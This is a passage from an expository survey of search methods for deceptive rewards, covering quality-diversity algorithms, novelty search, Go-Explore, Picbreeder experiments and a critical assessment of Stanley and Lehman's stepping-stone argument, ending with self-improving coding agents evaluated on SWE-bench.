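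BEACON can still miss a solution. Tang and colleagues warn that no method guided by a model like BEACON's can reliably find a rare behaviour in a small number of attempts if that behaviour occurs only in a tiny region of the parameter space and nearby candidates show no sign of it. They suggest spreading the first attempts more widely, or scheduling extra exploration when new behaviours stop appearing.

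## Combining novelty with reward: quality-diversity methods

Novelty search can get past a dead end, but it does little to refine what it finds. Once several maze robots have finished near the goal, another that finishes slightly closer gets almost no novelty score. A reward for being close to the goal would favour that small improvement as well as the dead end. Hybrid methods are designed to use the reward for refinement without eliminating the candidates that lead out of a trap.

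### Weighted sums and two-objective selection

The simplest hybrid scores each candidate by

(1 − w) · reward + w · novelty,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. In the seven-cell row, suppose again that earlier candidates ended in cells 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 lowers the reward by 1 and raises the novelty by 0.67, so the combined score rises only if w is above 0.6. If all rewards were twice as large, w would have to be above 0.75. The right weight therefore depends on the depth of a dip that the designer usually doesn't know about. A very high weight has its own cost. At w = 0.95, once three candidates have ended in cell 7, a fourth one there scores 0.5, while a first visit to cell 6 scores 0.95.

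Two-objective selection needs no weight to combine reward and novelty. It removes a candidate only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. In the row, reward falls from cell 3 to cell 6 while novelty rises, so none of these four cells is at least as good as another on both. Candidates in all four can therefore survive until one reaches cell 7.

This rule also protects useless candidates. In the maze without outer walls, the robot that has driven furthest into empty space is the most novel, so it survives no matter how low its reward is.

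Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, dealt with a similar problem in sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparators that each swap two numbers if they are out of order. The task is deceptive because a search may have to enlarge a network, or let it sort fewer inputs correctly, before it can find a smaller one that works. When errors, layers and comparators are three separate objectives, a network with a single comparator survives even though it sorts almost nothing.

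Shahrzad and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for errors to each of the two size objectives. They then picked the best 20% of candidates by these objectives and bred from the more novel half. In 480 runs on networks with 5 to 16 inputs, all methods found networks that sorted correctly, but this combination generally found the smallest ones. Mixing the objectives significantly improved the results for networks with nine or more inputs, and novelty improved them further for most networks with more than 11. In preliminary tests, adding novelty to the three separate objectives gave no comparable gain, so novelty was useful mainly after the objectives had excluded useless candidates.

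### Local competition

These hybrids still compare rewards across the whole population. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition, from 2011, compares each candidate only with others that behave similarly. Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe the procedure:

1. Find the candidate's nearest neighbours in behaviour (20 in their experiments).
2. Calculate its novelty from its distances to them.
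3. Calculate its local score, the share of these neighbours that have a lower reward.
4. Apply two-objective selection to novelty and the local score.

Suppose a crawling robot covers two metres and all similar crawlers cover less. Its local score is 100%, while a running robot that covers five metres scores 0% if all similar runners cover six. The crawler can therefore survive and improve even though every runner travels further. In its first demonstration, the method evolved virtual creatures with many different bodies and gaits in a single run of the algorithm.

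Pugh and colleagues introduced the name "quality diversity" for searches that keep the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour.

### MAP-Elites

The most widely used quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps one candidate in each:

1. Generate some random candidates and run them.
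2. Put each one in the cell that matches its behaviour descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate its candidate.
4. Run the mutant and find its cell.
5. Store the mutant if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 3.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) includes a problem that shows how a poorly scoring cell can lead to the best solution. In a small version, a buyer has to cover four jobs as cheaply as possible. A universal tool covers all four and costs 32. Four simple tools each cover one job and cost 1. The score is the total cost plus a penalty of 200 for every uncovered job, so lower is better. The descriptor is the number of jobs covered.

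| Jobs covered | Best selection in the cell | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | 800 |
| 1 | One simple tool | 601 |
| 2 | Two simple tools | 402 |
| 3 | Three simple tools | 203 |
| 4 | At first the universal tool | 32 |
| 4 | Later the four simple tools | 4 |

An algorithm that compares all selections by score soon settles on the universal tool, which scores 32. It discards any selection of three simple tools, because those score 203, which is worse. To improve on 32, it would have to drop the universal tool and add all four simple ones in a single mutation.

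MAP-Elites keeps the three simple tools because the universal tool, which covers four jobs, belongs in another cell. Eventually a mutation adds the missing simple tool. The new selection scores 4 and replaces the universal tool.

### Running times

Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with a score-only evolutionary algorithm on larger problems of this type. Both stored the same number of candidates and mutated them in the same way. The only difference was that in MAP-Elites a new candidate competed with the occupant of its cell, while in the score-only algorithm it competed with the worst candidate in the whole population.

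The tool problem is an example of set cover, where the task is to cover m elements with the cheapest choice from n sets. Qian and colleagues prove that MAP-Elites finds a solution costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum in an expected time of

O(mn(m + log n + log(w_max/w_min))),

where w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest costs of a set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio, apart from a constant factor. On large versions of the tool problem, the score-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to find anything cheaper than the universal tool.

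The second class of problems involves choosing at most k of n items when each addition brings diminishing returns. In one instance, 11 points on one side of a network are each connected to all 19 points on the other side, and the task is to choose 11 points that touch as many connections as possible. The best choice is the whole smaller side, which touches all 209 connections. Choosing 11 points from the larger side touches 121. Exchanging one of them for a point on the smaller side lowers the total to 119, and the total exceeds 121 only after four such exchanges.

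MAP-Elites has a cell for each number of chosen points, so it can start from an empty selection and add the most useful point each time. It reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score in an expected O(n²(log n + k)) evaluations, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction. On large instances like this one, the score-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to reach much more than half of the best possible score.

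The proofs for the score-only algorithm derive its enormous average from a very unlikely start, in which copies of one trapped candidate fill the whole population. With 50 tools, that start has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶, but escaping from it takes about 10⁸⁵ evaluations, so the average would be enormous even if nearly every run were fast. In the tool problem, however, ordinary runs get trapped too. About half of all random selections include the universal tool, and these selections soon replace the others because they cover every job.

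The proofs for MAP-Elites follow the steps of a simple greedy algorithm that achieves the same approximation ratios. They show that an archive can preserve the route to a good solution, provided the designer chooses cells along that route. A multi-objective algorithm that treats the descriptor as a second objective has the same guarantees, so the benefit is not unique to MAP-Elites.

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) analyses MAP-Elites on n-bit strings, with one cell for each possible number of ones. The algorithm fills all the cells in an expected O(n² log n) evaluations, whatever the score, because it always accepts a string for an empty cell. If the score depends only on the number of ones, filling the cells also finds the best string. For a single 20-bit trap, the paper's bound comes to about 8,000 evaluations, compared with about a million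 for random guessing and 10²⁶ for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm.

They also prove that MAP-Elites finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all points of a network with the lowest total weight. With n points and m possible links, it takes an expected O(n²m) evaluations unless the weights are extremely large. The cells here are defined by how many separate pieces the network still has, and each useful link joins two of those pieces.

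### Cells that preserve the stepping stones

The result for the 20-bit trap depends on how the cells are defined. In the variant whose best string is an unknown mixture of ten ones and ten zeros, the score leads towards the opposite string, which also has ten ones and so falls in the same cell. A string one flip away from the best string shares a cell with strings one flip away from the opposite string, and the strings near the opposite score much higher. MAP-Elites therefore discards the stepping stones, just as a score-only algorithm would. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of some bits invalidates their proof.

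Cells that are too wide cause a similar problem. In the original 20-bit trap, three cells could hold the strings with 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20 ones. The score favours fewer ones, so the last cell soon contains a string with 14. Its six zeros must then all flip at once to produce the all-ones string, which takes about 390 million evaluations on average. When each cell covers k different numbers of ones, for k of 2 or more, Bossek and Sudholt's bound for filling all cells grows as n^(k+1)/(√k · 4^k).

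Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptors in large mazes with several dead ends and several routes to the goal. One was the robot's final position. The other recorded which of four compass directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of a trial, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. They ran each method 20 times per maze, with a million evaluations per run.

When behavior was described by a robot's final position, all the novelty and quality-diversity methods got significantly further than an algorithm that selected only for closeness to the goal, but they all did significantly worse than it when behavior was described only by the directions the robot faced. A robot can face every combination of directions without leaving a dead end, so a method can fill every cell without finding the way out. In a smaller maze, three runs of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells, but many of the robots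 only drove around inside the main dead end.

Local competition using final position did about as well as pure novelty search, so adding the reward did not trap the search again. Designers sometimes want variety in a feature that has little to do with success, such as direction. In that case, Pugh and colleagues recommend adding a second descriptor to guide the search past dead ends. They suggest testing whether a descriptor can do this by checking that novelty search with it gets better results than search with the reward alone.

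MAP-Elites can also lose useful candidates because it keeps only the best one in each cell. Giving each cell a second place, which accepted a lower-scoring newcomer 30% of the time, significantly improved progress in both large mazes when the descriptor was final position.

### Novelty in evolution strategies

Random mutation works poorly on neural networks with very many parameters. Evolution strategies try many small random changes around one set of parameters, then move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) adds novelty to this score. One version, NSR-ES, gives reward and novelty equal weight. Another, NSRA-ES, starts with reward alone, shifts weight to novelty when the best reward stops improving, and shifts it back when the reward improves again.

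These methods were tested on Atari games and on a simulated humanoid that earned reward for moving forward, with a three-sided enclosure straight ahead. With an ordinary evolution strategy, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there. The versions that included novelty learned to walk around it. If the weight between novelty and reward is adaptive, the designer doesn't have to guess in advance how far reward must fall before it can rise, but the weight changes only after progress has stalled.

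Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, improved the measure of novelty. If a policy is partly random, a single final position may not describe it well. For example, a policy that ends five metres to the left or five metres to the right with equal probability has the same average position as one that always ends in the middle. Their method, behaviour-guided evolution strategies, compares the full distributions of outcomes by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example the distance is five metres. The method scores a changed policy by

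(1 − β) · (gain in reward) + β · (distance from the current policy's behaviour).

In tests by Pacchiano and colleagues, a point or a four-legged robot lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from a goal behind a barrier. Policies that went around the barrier earned a higher total, so the reward was deceptive rather than wrong. The researchers ran each method five times. Of the methods, which included NSR-ES and a policy-gradient method with noisy networks, only theirs reached the goal in both tasks. With the barrier in place, the four-legged robot did not even learn to walk forwards under the ordinary evolution strategy.

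MAP-Elites benefits from the same kind of update. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Madhavan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the algorithm's random mutations with evolution strategies. On control tasks with strongly deceptive rewards, the combination explored about as well as the leading methods of the time. It also found ways for a damaged robot to keep moving in a task where ordinary MAP-Elites failed.

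### Go-Explore

All these methods store or change whole policies. Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues introduced, instead stores the places an agent has reached and a way to get back to each one:

1. Choose a stored place, favouring those the agent has rarely visited.
2. Return there without exploring on the way, for instance by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
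4. Store each new place. For a known place, store the new route if it has a higher score or is shorter.

In the seven-cell row, returning to a stored cell before exploring greatly shortens the search. Suppose the agent picks a stored cell at random, returns to it and makes one random move. Before it reaches cell 7, it has at most six cells to choose from, and one move in three goes right. Each new cell therefore takes at most 18 attempts on average, and reaching cell 7 takes at most 72, compared with 810,000 episodes for the epsilon-greedy agent.

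Go-Explore's advantage over random movement grows with the distance to the reward. If the reward of 10 were 20 steps away and the episode were just long enough to reach it, Go-Explore would need at most 1,320 attempts on average, while an agent moving at random would need about 3.5 billion episodes.

In Atari games, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a tiny picture and treats screens with the same picture as the same place. A stored sequence of actions may fail if the game is even slightly random, so a second phase uses the best sequences as demonstrations to train a policy. Go-Explore beat the previous best results on every Atari game considered hard to explore. It also learned the robot-arm shelf task that a policy-gradient algorithm had failed to learn. Many of these tasks have sparse rather than deceptive rewards, but returning first helps with both, because the agent can keep exploring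 from a place with a low score.

Restoring a saved state is impossible for a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to return to stored places, which avoids the need to restore states but requires the agent to learn the way back.

### Policy gradients and recent methods

Since 2021, several methods have added policy gradients to MAP-Elites. The usual gradient raises a stored policy's reward, and some methods add a second that moves the policy's behaviour towards empty regions of the archive. In *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) also vary how each candidate policy learns. Each candidate can use only part of its network and has its own value estimates and stored experience, so candidates can improve in different directions even with the same reward.

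*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) replaces the hand-made descriptor. The method summarises how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, then finds the few dimensions in which the stored policies differ most. This could reveal differences that a designer would miss. But the method gives more weight to policies with higher rewards when choosing these dimensions, so in a deceptive task it might overlook the features that distinguish low-scoring stepping stones from other poor policies.

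Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without an archive. Their method, RePPO, trains a small group of policies together and builds on an objective that adds up their qualities f and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair:

Σ f_i − Σ √(f_i · f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖²/ℓ²).

The second sum covers all pairs of policies, b is a policy's behaviour, and ℓ sets how far apart two behaviours must be to count as different. Two identical policies of quality 100 are together worth 200 − 100 = 100, the same as one alone. If the second policy had a quality of 64 but its behaviour were 2ℓ away from the first policy's, the pair would be worth 162.5.

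Hedayatian and colleagues show that an ordinary policy gradient can optimize this objective if each policy's reward includes a term for moving away from similar policies. The exact formula can reward a policy for lowering its own task reward. This made training unstable, so RePPO always gives the task reward full weight and limits the reward for moving away from other policies.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the policies trained independently with PPO all patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO moved some of its policies into shallower water. In four of five runs, its best policy stayed just below the surface and scored higher than every independently trained policy. RePPO seems to have escaped a local optimum in a game that was not designed to test for one.

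RePPO also trained groups of five language models on mathematics problems. A classifier could tell which model had written a solution 81–82% of the time, compared with 41–53% for independently trained models. The models' accuracy on the problems fell by about one percentage point. The solutions differed mostly in presentation, such as added Python code or itemised text, so these differences are unlikely to help a model stuck on a poor method.

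| Method | Main tests | Designed to be deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| NSRA-ES, 2017 | Humanoid facing an enclosure, Atari games | Yes, the humanoid task |
| Behaviour-guided evolution strategies, 2019 | Two agents facing a barrier | Yes |
| MAP-Elites with evolution strategies, 2020 | Control tasks, recovery from damage | Yes, some of the control tasks |
| AutoQD, 2025 | Six standard control tasks | No |
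| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Standard control tasks | No |
| RePPO, 2026 | Control tasks, Atari games, mathematics problems | No |

The three most recent methods in the table may well handle deceptive rewards, but apart from Seaquest, their results provide little evidence either way. Their results on ordinary tasks mainly show that a method can produce varied policies without losing much reward.

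### Costs

Keeping many kinds of behaviour takes a lot of training. *Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources* (2024) notes that these algorithms need many samples and a large amount of memory on graphics processors. Its method, RefQD, saves memory by sharing part of the network among all stored policies. In Hedayatian and colleagues' Atari tests, RefQD had an archive of 1,000 cells and used 86.4 million steps. RePPO trained eight policies for a total of 80 million steps and scored much higher.

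An archive also grows quickly with the number of features in the descriptor. With ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells, five need 100,000 and ten need ten billion. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) calls dividing the behaviour space into cells the main challenge of MAP-Elites, because the division depends heavily on the problem. Some variants fix the number of cells in advance and spread them over the space, but adding features then widens the cells, and stepping stones can be lost again.

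A small group of policies avoids these drawbacks but has less room for behaviours that score badly at first. In the tool problem, a group of two could hold the universal tool and one cheaper selection, while the five-cell archive had a place for every step on the way to the best solution. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that archives are still better for covering a whole space of behaviours.

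## The argument that pursuing a fixed objective defeats itself

Quality-diversity methods protect stepping stones but still use the reward. Lehman and Stanley go further, arguing that setting out to reach a very ambitious goal often keeps a search from reaching it. They first made this argument about evolved robots and pictures, and later extended it to science, education and art.

### The stepping-stone argument

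In 2011, Lehman and Stanley proposed that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A search can reach an ambitious goal only by way of stepping stones.
2. Stepping stones seldom resemble the goal.
3. An objective rewards candidates for resembling the goal.
4. A search that follows the objective therefore throws away the stepping stones it needs.

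One of their examples is that humans descend from flatworms, but nobody could have picked out the right flatworm by looking for human features. They also quote John Stuart Mill, who called it a fallacy to assume that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon.

The conclusion depends on what the objective rewards and which candidates the search keeps. An objective that rewards known subgoals rewards stepping stones directly, whether or not they resemble the goal. A search can also keep low-scoring candidates, as MAP-Elites does when no better candidate shares their cell. The argument is therefore most convincing when the score measures closeness to the goal and the search keeps only the highest scorers.

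### Weak, middle and strong claims

The weak claim is that some objectives mislead a search. Trap functions and the hard maze are enough to establish it.

The middle claim is that an objective misleads more as the goal gets more ambitious. A simple calculation shows why this might be true. If each stepping stone on a route has a 90% chance of scoring higher than the one before, the chance that the score rises at every step is 35% for a ten-step route but only 0.5% for a 50-step route. However, a distant goal need not be deceptive if enough routes lead to it. With 1,000 independent 50-step routes, the chance that the score rises at every step of at least one route is 99.4%.

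Lehman and Stanley used the 360 random mazes to test the middle claim, with the length of the shortest route as the measure of ambition. They report that novelty search coped significantly better with harder mazes than the distance reward did. But they compared the intercepts of the lines fitted to the results, which shows only that novelty search solved more mazes overall. They would have needed a difference in slopes to show that the distance reward becomes relatively worse as mazes get harder, so the experiment provides little support for the middle claim.

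According to *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book holds that objectives are "not only useless but actively detrimental" to ambitious goals in society and culture. In the review's example, someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, although they were an important step towards the first computers.

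In the University of Central Florida's announcement of the book, Stanley described its central idea as the historical claim that our greatest achievements did not come from having them as the original objective. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that objectives do harm. Someone who tried to build a computer too early might have failed without delaying the invention of the vacuum tube.

Lehman and Stanley's most prominent example of a search without a final goal is natural evolution. They point out that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single-celled ones, so selection for reproduction alone seems to explain complexity poorly. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they acknowledge that this view is controversial among biologists and that there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than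 a search with an objective. The claim in their later book goes well beyond these statements.

### Picbreeder

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, picked one or more as parents, and received a new set of offspring. Users could publish their results for others to breed further.

Each picture came from a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's brightness or colour. Its nodes compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian gives the same result for x and −x, so a single node can make a whole picture symmetrical. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolved these networks.

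Most possible CPPNs produce shapeless blobs, but Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting pictures, including faces, cars and butterflies. The ancestors of these pictures often looked quite different from them. The Skull, one of the best known, took 74 generations, and its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users who set out to breed a particular thing, such as a flower, usually failed.

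Picbreeder had no overall objective, but its users pursued their own goals. They chose pictures they liked, and someone who noticed a faint face could select for a clearer one. The site is therefore better evidence for searching with many short-lived goals and a shared archive than for searching with no goals.

### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six Picbreeder images as explicit targets. They used the same algorithm and type of network, but replaced the human user with a score for similarity to the target. The score compared the brightness of each pixel and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs per target, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations.

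| Target | Original generations | Original connections | Successful runs | Generations in successful runs | Connections in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

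A full run evaluated 4.5 million images without finding the Skull, while the original line of descent needed about 1,100. The same algorithm had already produced the Skull, so the run did not fail because the algorithm was incapable of producing it.

Woolley and Stanley expected the objection that a better similarity score would have succeeded. They reply that a more accurate score would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would have been penalised more heavily. This is a good reply to proposals for a more exact comparison of pixels, but it is less convincing against a score that rewards general features, such as symmetry, before details.

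Missing stepping stones do not explain all the failures either. The Simple target was a random first-generation image, so it needed no intermediate pictures, yet six of 20 runs missed it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure and left only the five connection weights to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Much of the difficulty here seems to come from evolving the structure and the weights together.

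The experiment also did not test whether a search without an objective could find the Skull a second time, which Woolley and Stanley say would be virtually impossible for a human user. The results show that the similarity score was a poor way to reach these targets, but not that abandoning it would have worked better.

### What the Skull looks like inside a network

Gradient descent can reproduce the Skull. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it on the correct colour of every pixel. The trained network produced an effectively identical image. The same training failed on the irregular network structures that NEAT had evolved, so whether a search aimed at the Skull can reach it depends on the learner and the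 network as well as the objective.

Kumar and colleagues then compared how the two networks produced the image. Each node's output can be drawn as a picture, so they could follow the Skull's construction layer by layer. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate nodes corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the image became symmetrical only in the final layer, and the earlier layers contained unrelated patterns.

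Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the Skull open its mouth or wink, while in the trained network it distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, as did training with the more common ReLU nodes.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in separate pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

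This shifts the argument from reaching a goal to what a search can do afterwards. Two networks that score equally well may differ greatly as stepping stones to later discoveries, and a score based only on their output doesn't measure that difference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of discovery caused the difference. The Skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they had faces, so later changes built on that symmetry, while gradient descent fitted a network directly to the finished picture.

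The comparison does not isolate the effect of having an objective, because the algorithm, the growth of the network and the human taste for symmetry also differed. Kumar and colleagues argue that NEAT alone is not responsible, citing the larger networks that Woolley and Stanley obtained when they gave NEAT a target. But those networks come from the three simplest images. In the failed Skull runs whose results Woolley and Stanley show, the final networks had 22 to 29 connections, compared with 57 in the original.

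Whether large models have the same problem is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify such procedures, or might only hide the problem by covering more cases. Testing only the model's answers can't distinguish these possibilities.

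### Is novelty an objective too?

A critic can object that novelty search also maximises a score, so it cannot show that objectives are unnecessary. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective normally describes a region the search should reach. Novelty favours no particular region, and it changes as the search discovers more behaviours.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that novelty search does have a fixed objective, but for the archive as a whole. The archive should cover the space, so that no point is far from a stored one, while keeping the stored points well apart. Wiegand ran a simplified novelty search for 500 generations in an unbounded five-dimensional space. Coverage stopped improving with all seven population settings, although there was always more space to explore.

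By definition, how well the archive is spaced depends on the smallest distance between stored points, but Wiegand describes an estimate based on the largest. If that description is accurate, the rising values presented as evidence of convergence could mean that the archive was still expanding. The search also measured distances between parameters instead of behaviours.

Novelty search does optimise something, and the designer still has to choose the space in which novelty is measured. But this objection only slightly weakens the stepping-stone argument, which is against rewarding resemblance to a fixed goal. Covering a space of behaviours does not require any candidate to resemble that goal.

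### Large behaviour spaces and uniform sampling

A more serious problem is that novelty search may wander indefinitely in a large space, as it did in the maze without outer walls. Lehman and Stanley reply that physics and walls usually limit what a robot can do, but this does not help where such limits are missing.

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue in *Novelty search* (2019) that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because a designer can't sample behaviours directly and can only choose a network's parameters. Most random networks may do much the same thing, such as drive into the nearest wall.

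In the hard maze, sampling behaviours uniformly would take about 500 attempts on average to reach the goal. Novelty search needed about 35,000, so most of its effort went into finding networks that could reach the less accessible places. If the goal were one in a billion behaviours, even uniform sampling would need a billion attempts. The theory explains why novelty search can escape a dead end, but it suggests that the method is a poor way to find a rare, ambitious goal.

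Novelty search may do more than sample the behaviour space uniformly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) propose that it keeps favouring evolvable candidates, whose offspring behave in new ways, even after it has reached the limits of that space. Such candidates would be good starting points for further search, but they are not necessarily closer to any particular goal.

### Successes chosen after the fact

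The Skull attracted attention because it turned out well. When we look back from any remarkable result, including an invention, we see the odd ancestors that happened to lead to it but not the many lines that led nowhere. To compare planned and unplanned searches fairly, we would need to count the failures of both and the effort each one took.

Woolley and Stanley reply by suggesting that a search be judged by the variety of its discoveries rather than by whether it finds a particular picture such as the Skull. Picbreeder consistently produced interesting pictures, and it did not have to produce the same ones each time, just as evolution does not have to produce the same organism twice.

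Counting any interesting picture as a success is reasonable for a site that exists to produce pictures, but finding any interesting picture is easier than finding a particular one. Suppose 10,000 pictures would count as interesting, and each has a one in a million chance of appearing in a given attempt. A search finds one of them in about 100 attempts on average, while finding one particular picture takes about a million. Picbreeder's success at the easier task is weak evidence about how to reach a specific goal that someone needs.

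### Better objectives and direct optimisation

If an objective doesn't reward stepping stones, the designer could reward them separately or set a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that this requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, which is harder for more ambitious goals. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about the order of training data, asking whether a model should learn about toasters before ovens. They expect a better order to help, but not to solve the problem completely.

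Lehman and Stanley also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. These theorems rule out a universal cure for deception, but they apply to novelty search too. Any method needs some information about the problem to do better than chance.

That information can be modest. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, a person picked promising robots, and the computer then bred from them, searched for novelty or optimised a reward. In the deceptive mazes, this method found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The person could recognise a useful step without defining it in advance. The result supports the idea that stepping stones matter, but also shows that it helps to know where a search should go.

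Direct optimisation has also achieved a lot. Language models learn arithmetic and programming largely from the fixed objective of predicting text. This objective rewards easy regularities, such as spelling, well before difficult ones, so it provides many of its own stepping stones. A large network may also have far more possible routes to improvement than a small evolved one and, as in the earlier calculation, only one has to lead uphill.

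Small problems have a guarantee similar to the one for policy gradients with exploratory starts. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) restates the policy improvement theorem for finite problems with discounted rewards, where the current state contains all the relevant information. In these problems, changing the action in a single state is enough to improve any policy that is not optimal. But most interesting problems are too large for a learner to evaluate every state.

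Defenders of the strong claim can answer that the goals reached by direct optimisation were not ambitious enough. Lehman and Stanley accept objectives that are "not-too-ambitious". But if a goal counts as ambitious only when direct pursuit fails, the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires a measure of ambition that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as route length in the random mazes.

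### Descendants of self-improving coding agents

Self-improving coding agents allow a more direct test of whether a score identifies good stepping stones. These agents use a language model to modify their own code, and each new version gets a score on a benchmark of programming tasks.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of all agent versions that still work. When choosing which version to modify, it favours those with high scores and few offspring, so weaker versions can also be chosen. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, its best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first version. Some of that agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A control that always modified the latest version improved much less.

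The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Its method therefore rates an agent by the combined results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its offspring solve 45%, 47% and 48%. Agent B solves only 40%, but its offspring solve 50%, 55% and 60%. A search based on the agents' own scores would continue from A, while one based on their offspring's scores would continue from B. In the experiments, estimates based on descendants' results predicted the success of later descendants better than the agent's own score did. The method also produced better agents than the *Darwin Gödel Machine* with less computing time.

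These results support the weak claim, since the highest-scoring agent was not always the best one to build on. But they count against the strong claim, because both systems improved on the fixed benchmark they were optimising for. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* still used the benchmark, but judged an agent by how well its descendants scored, which rewards stepping stones without anyone having to recognise them in advance. This measure is not very informative until an agent has some descendants, and an agent whose advantage would appear only after many generations may never get enough of them.
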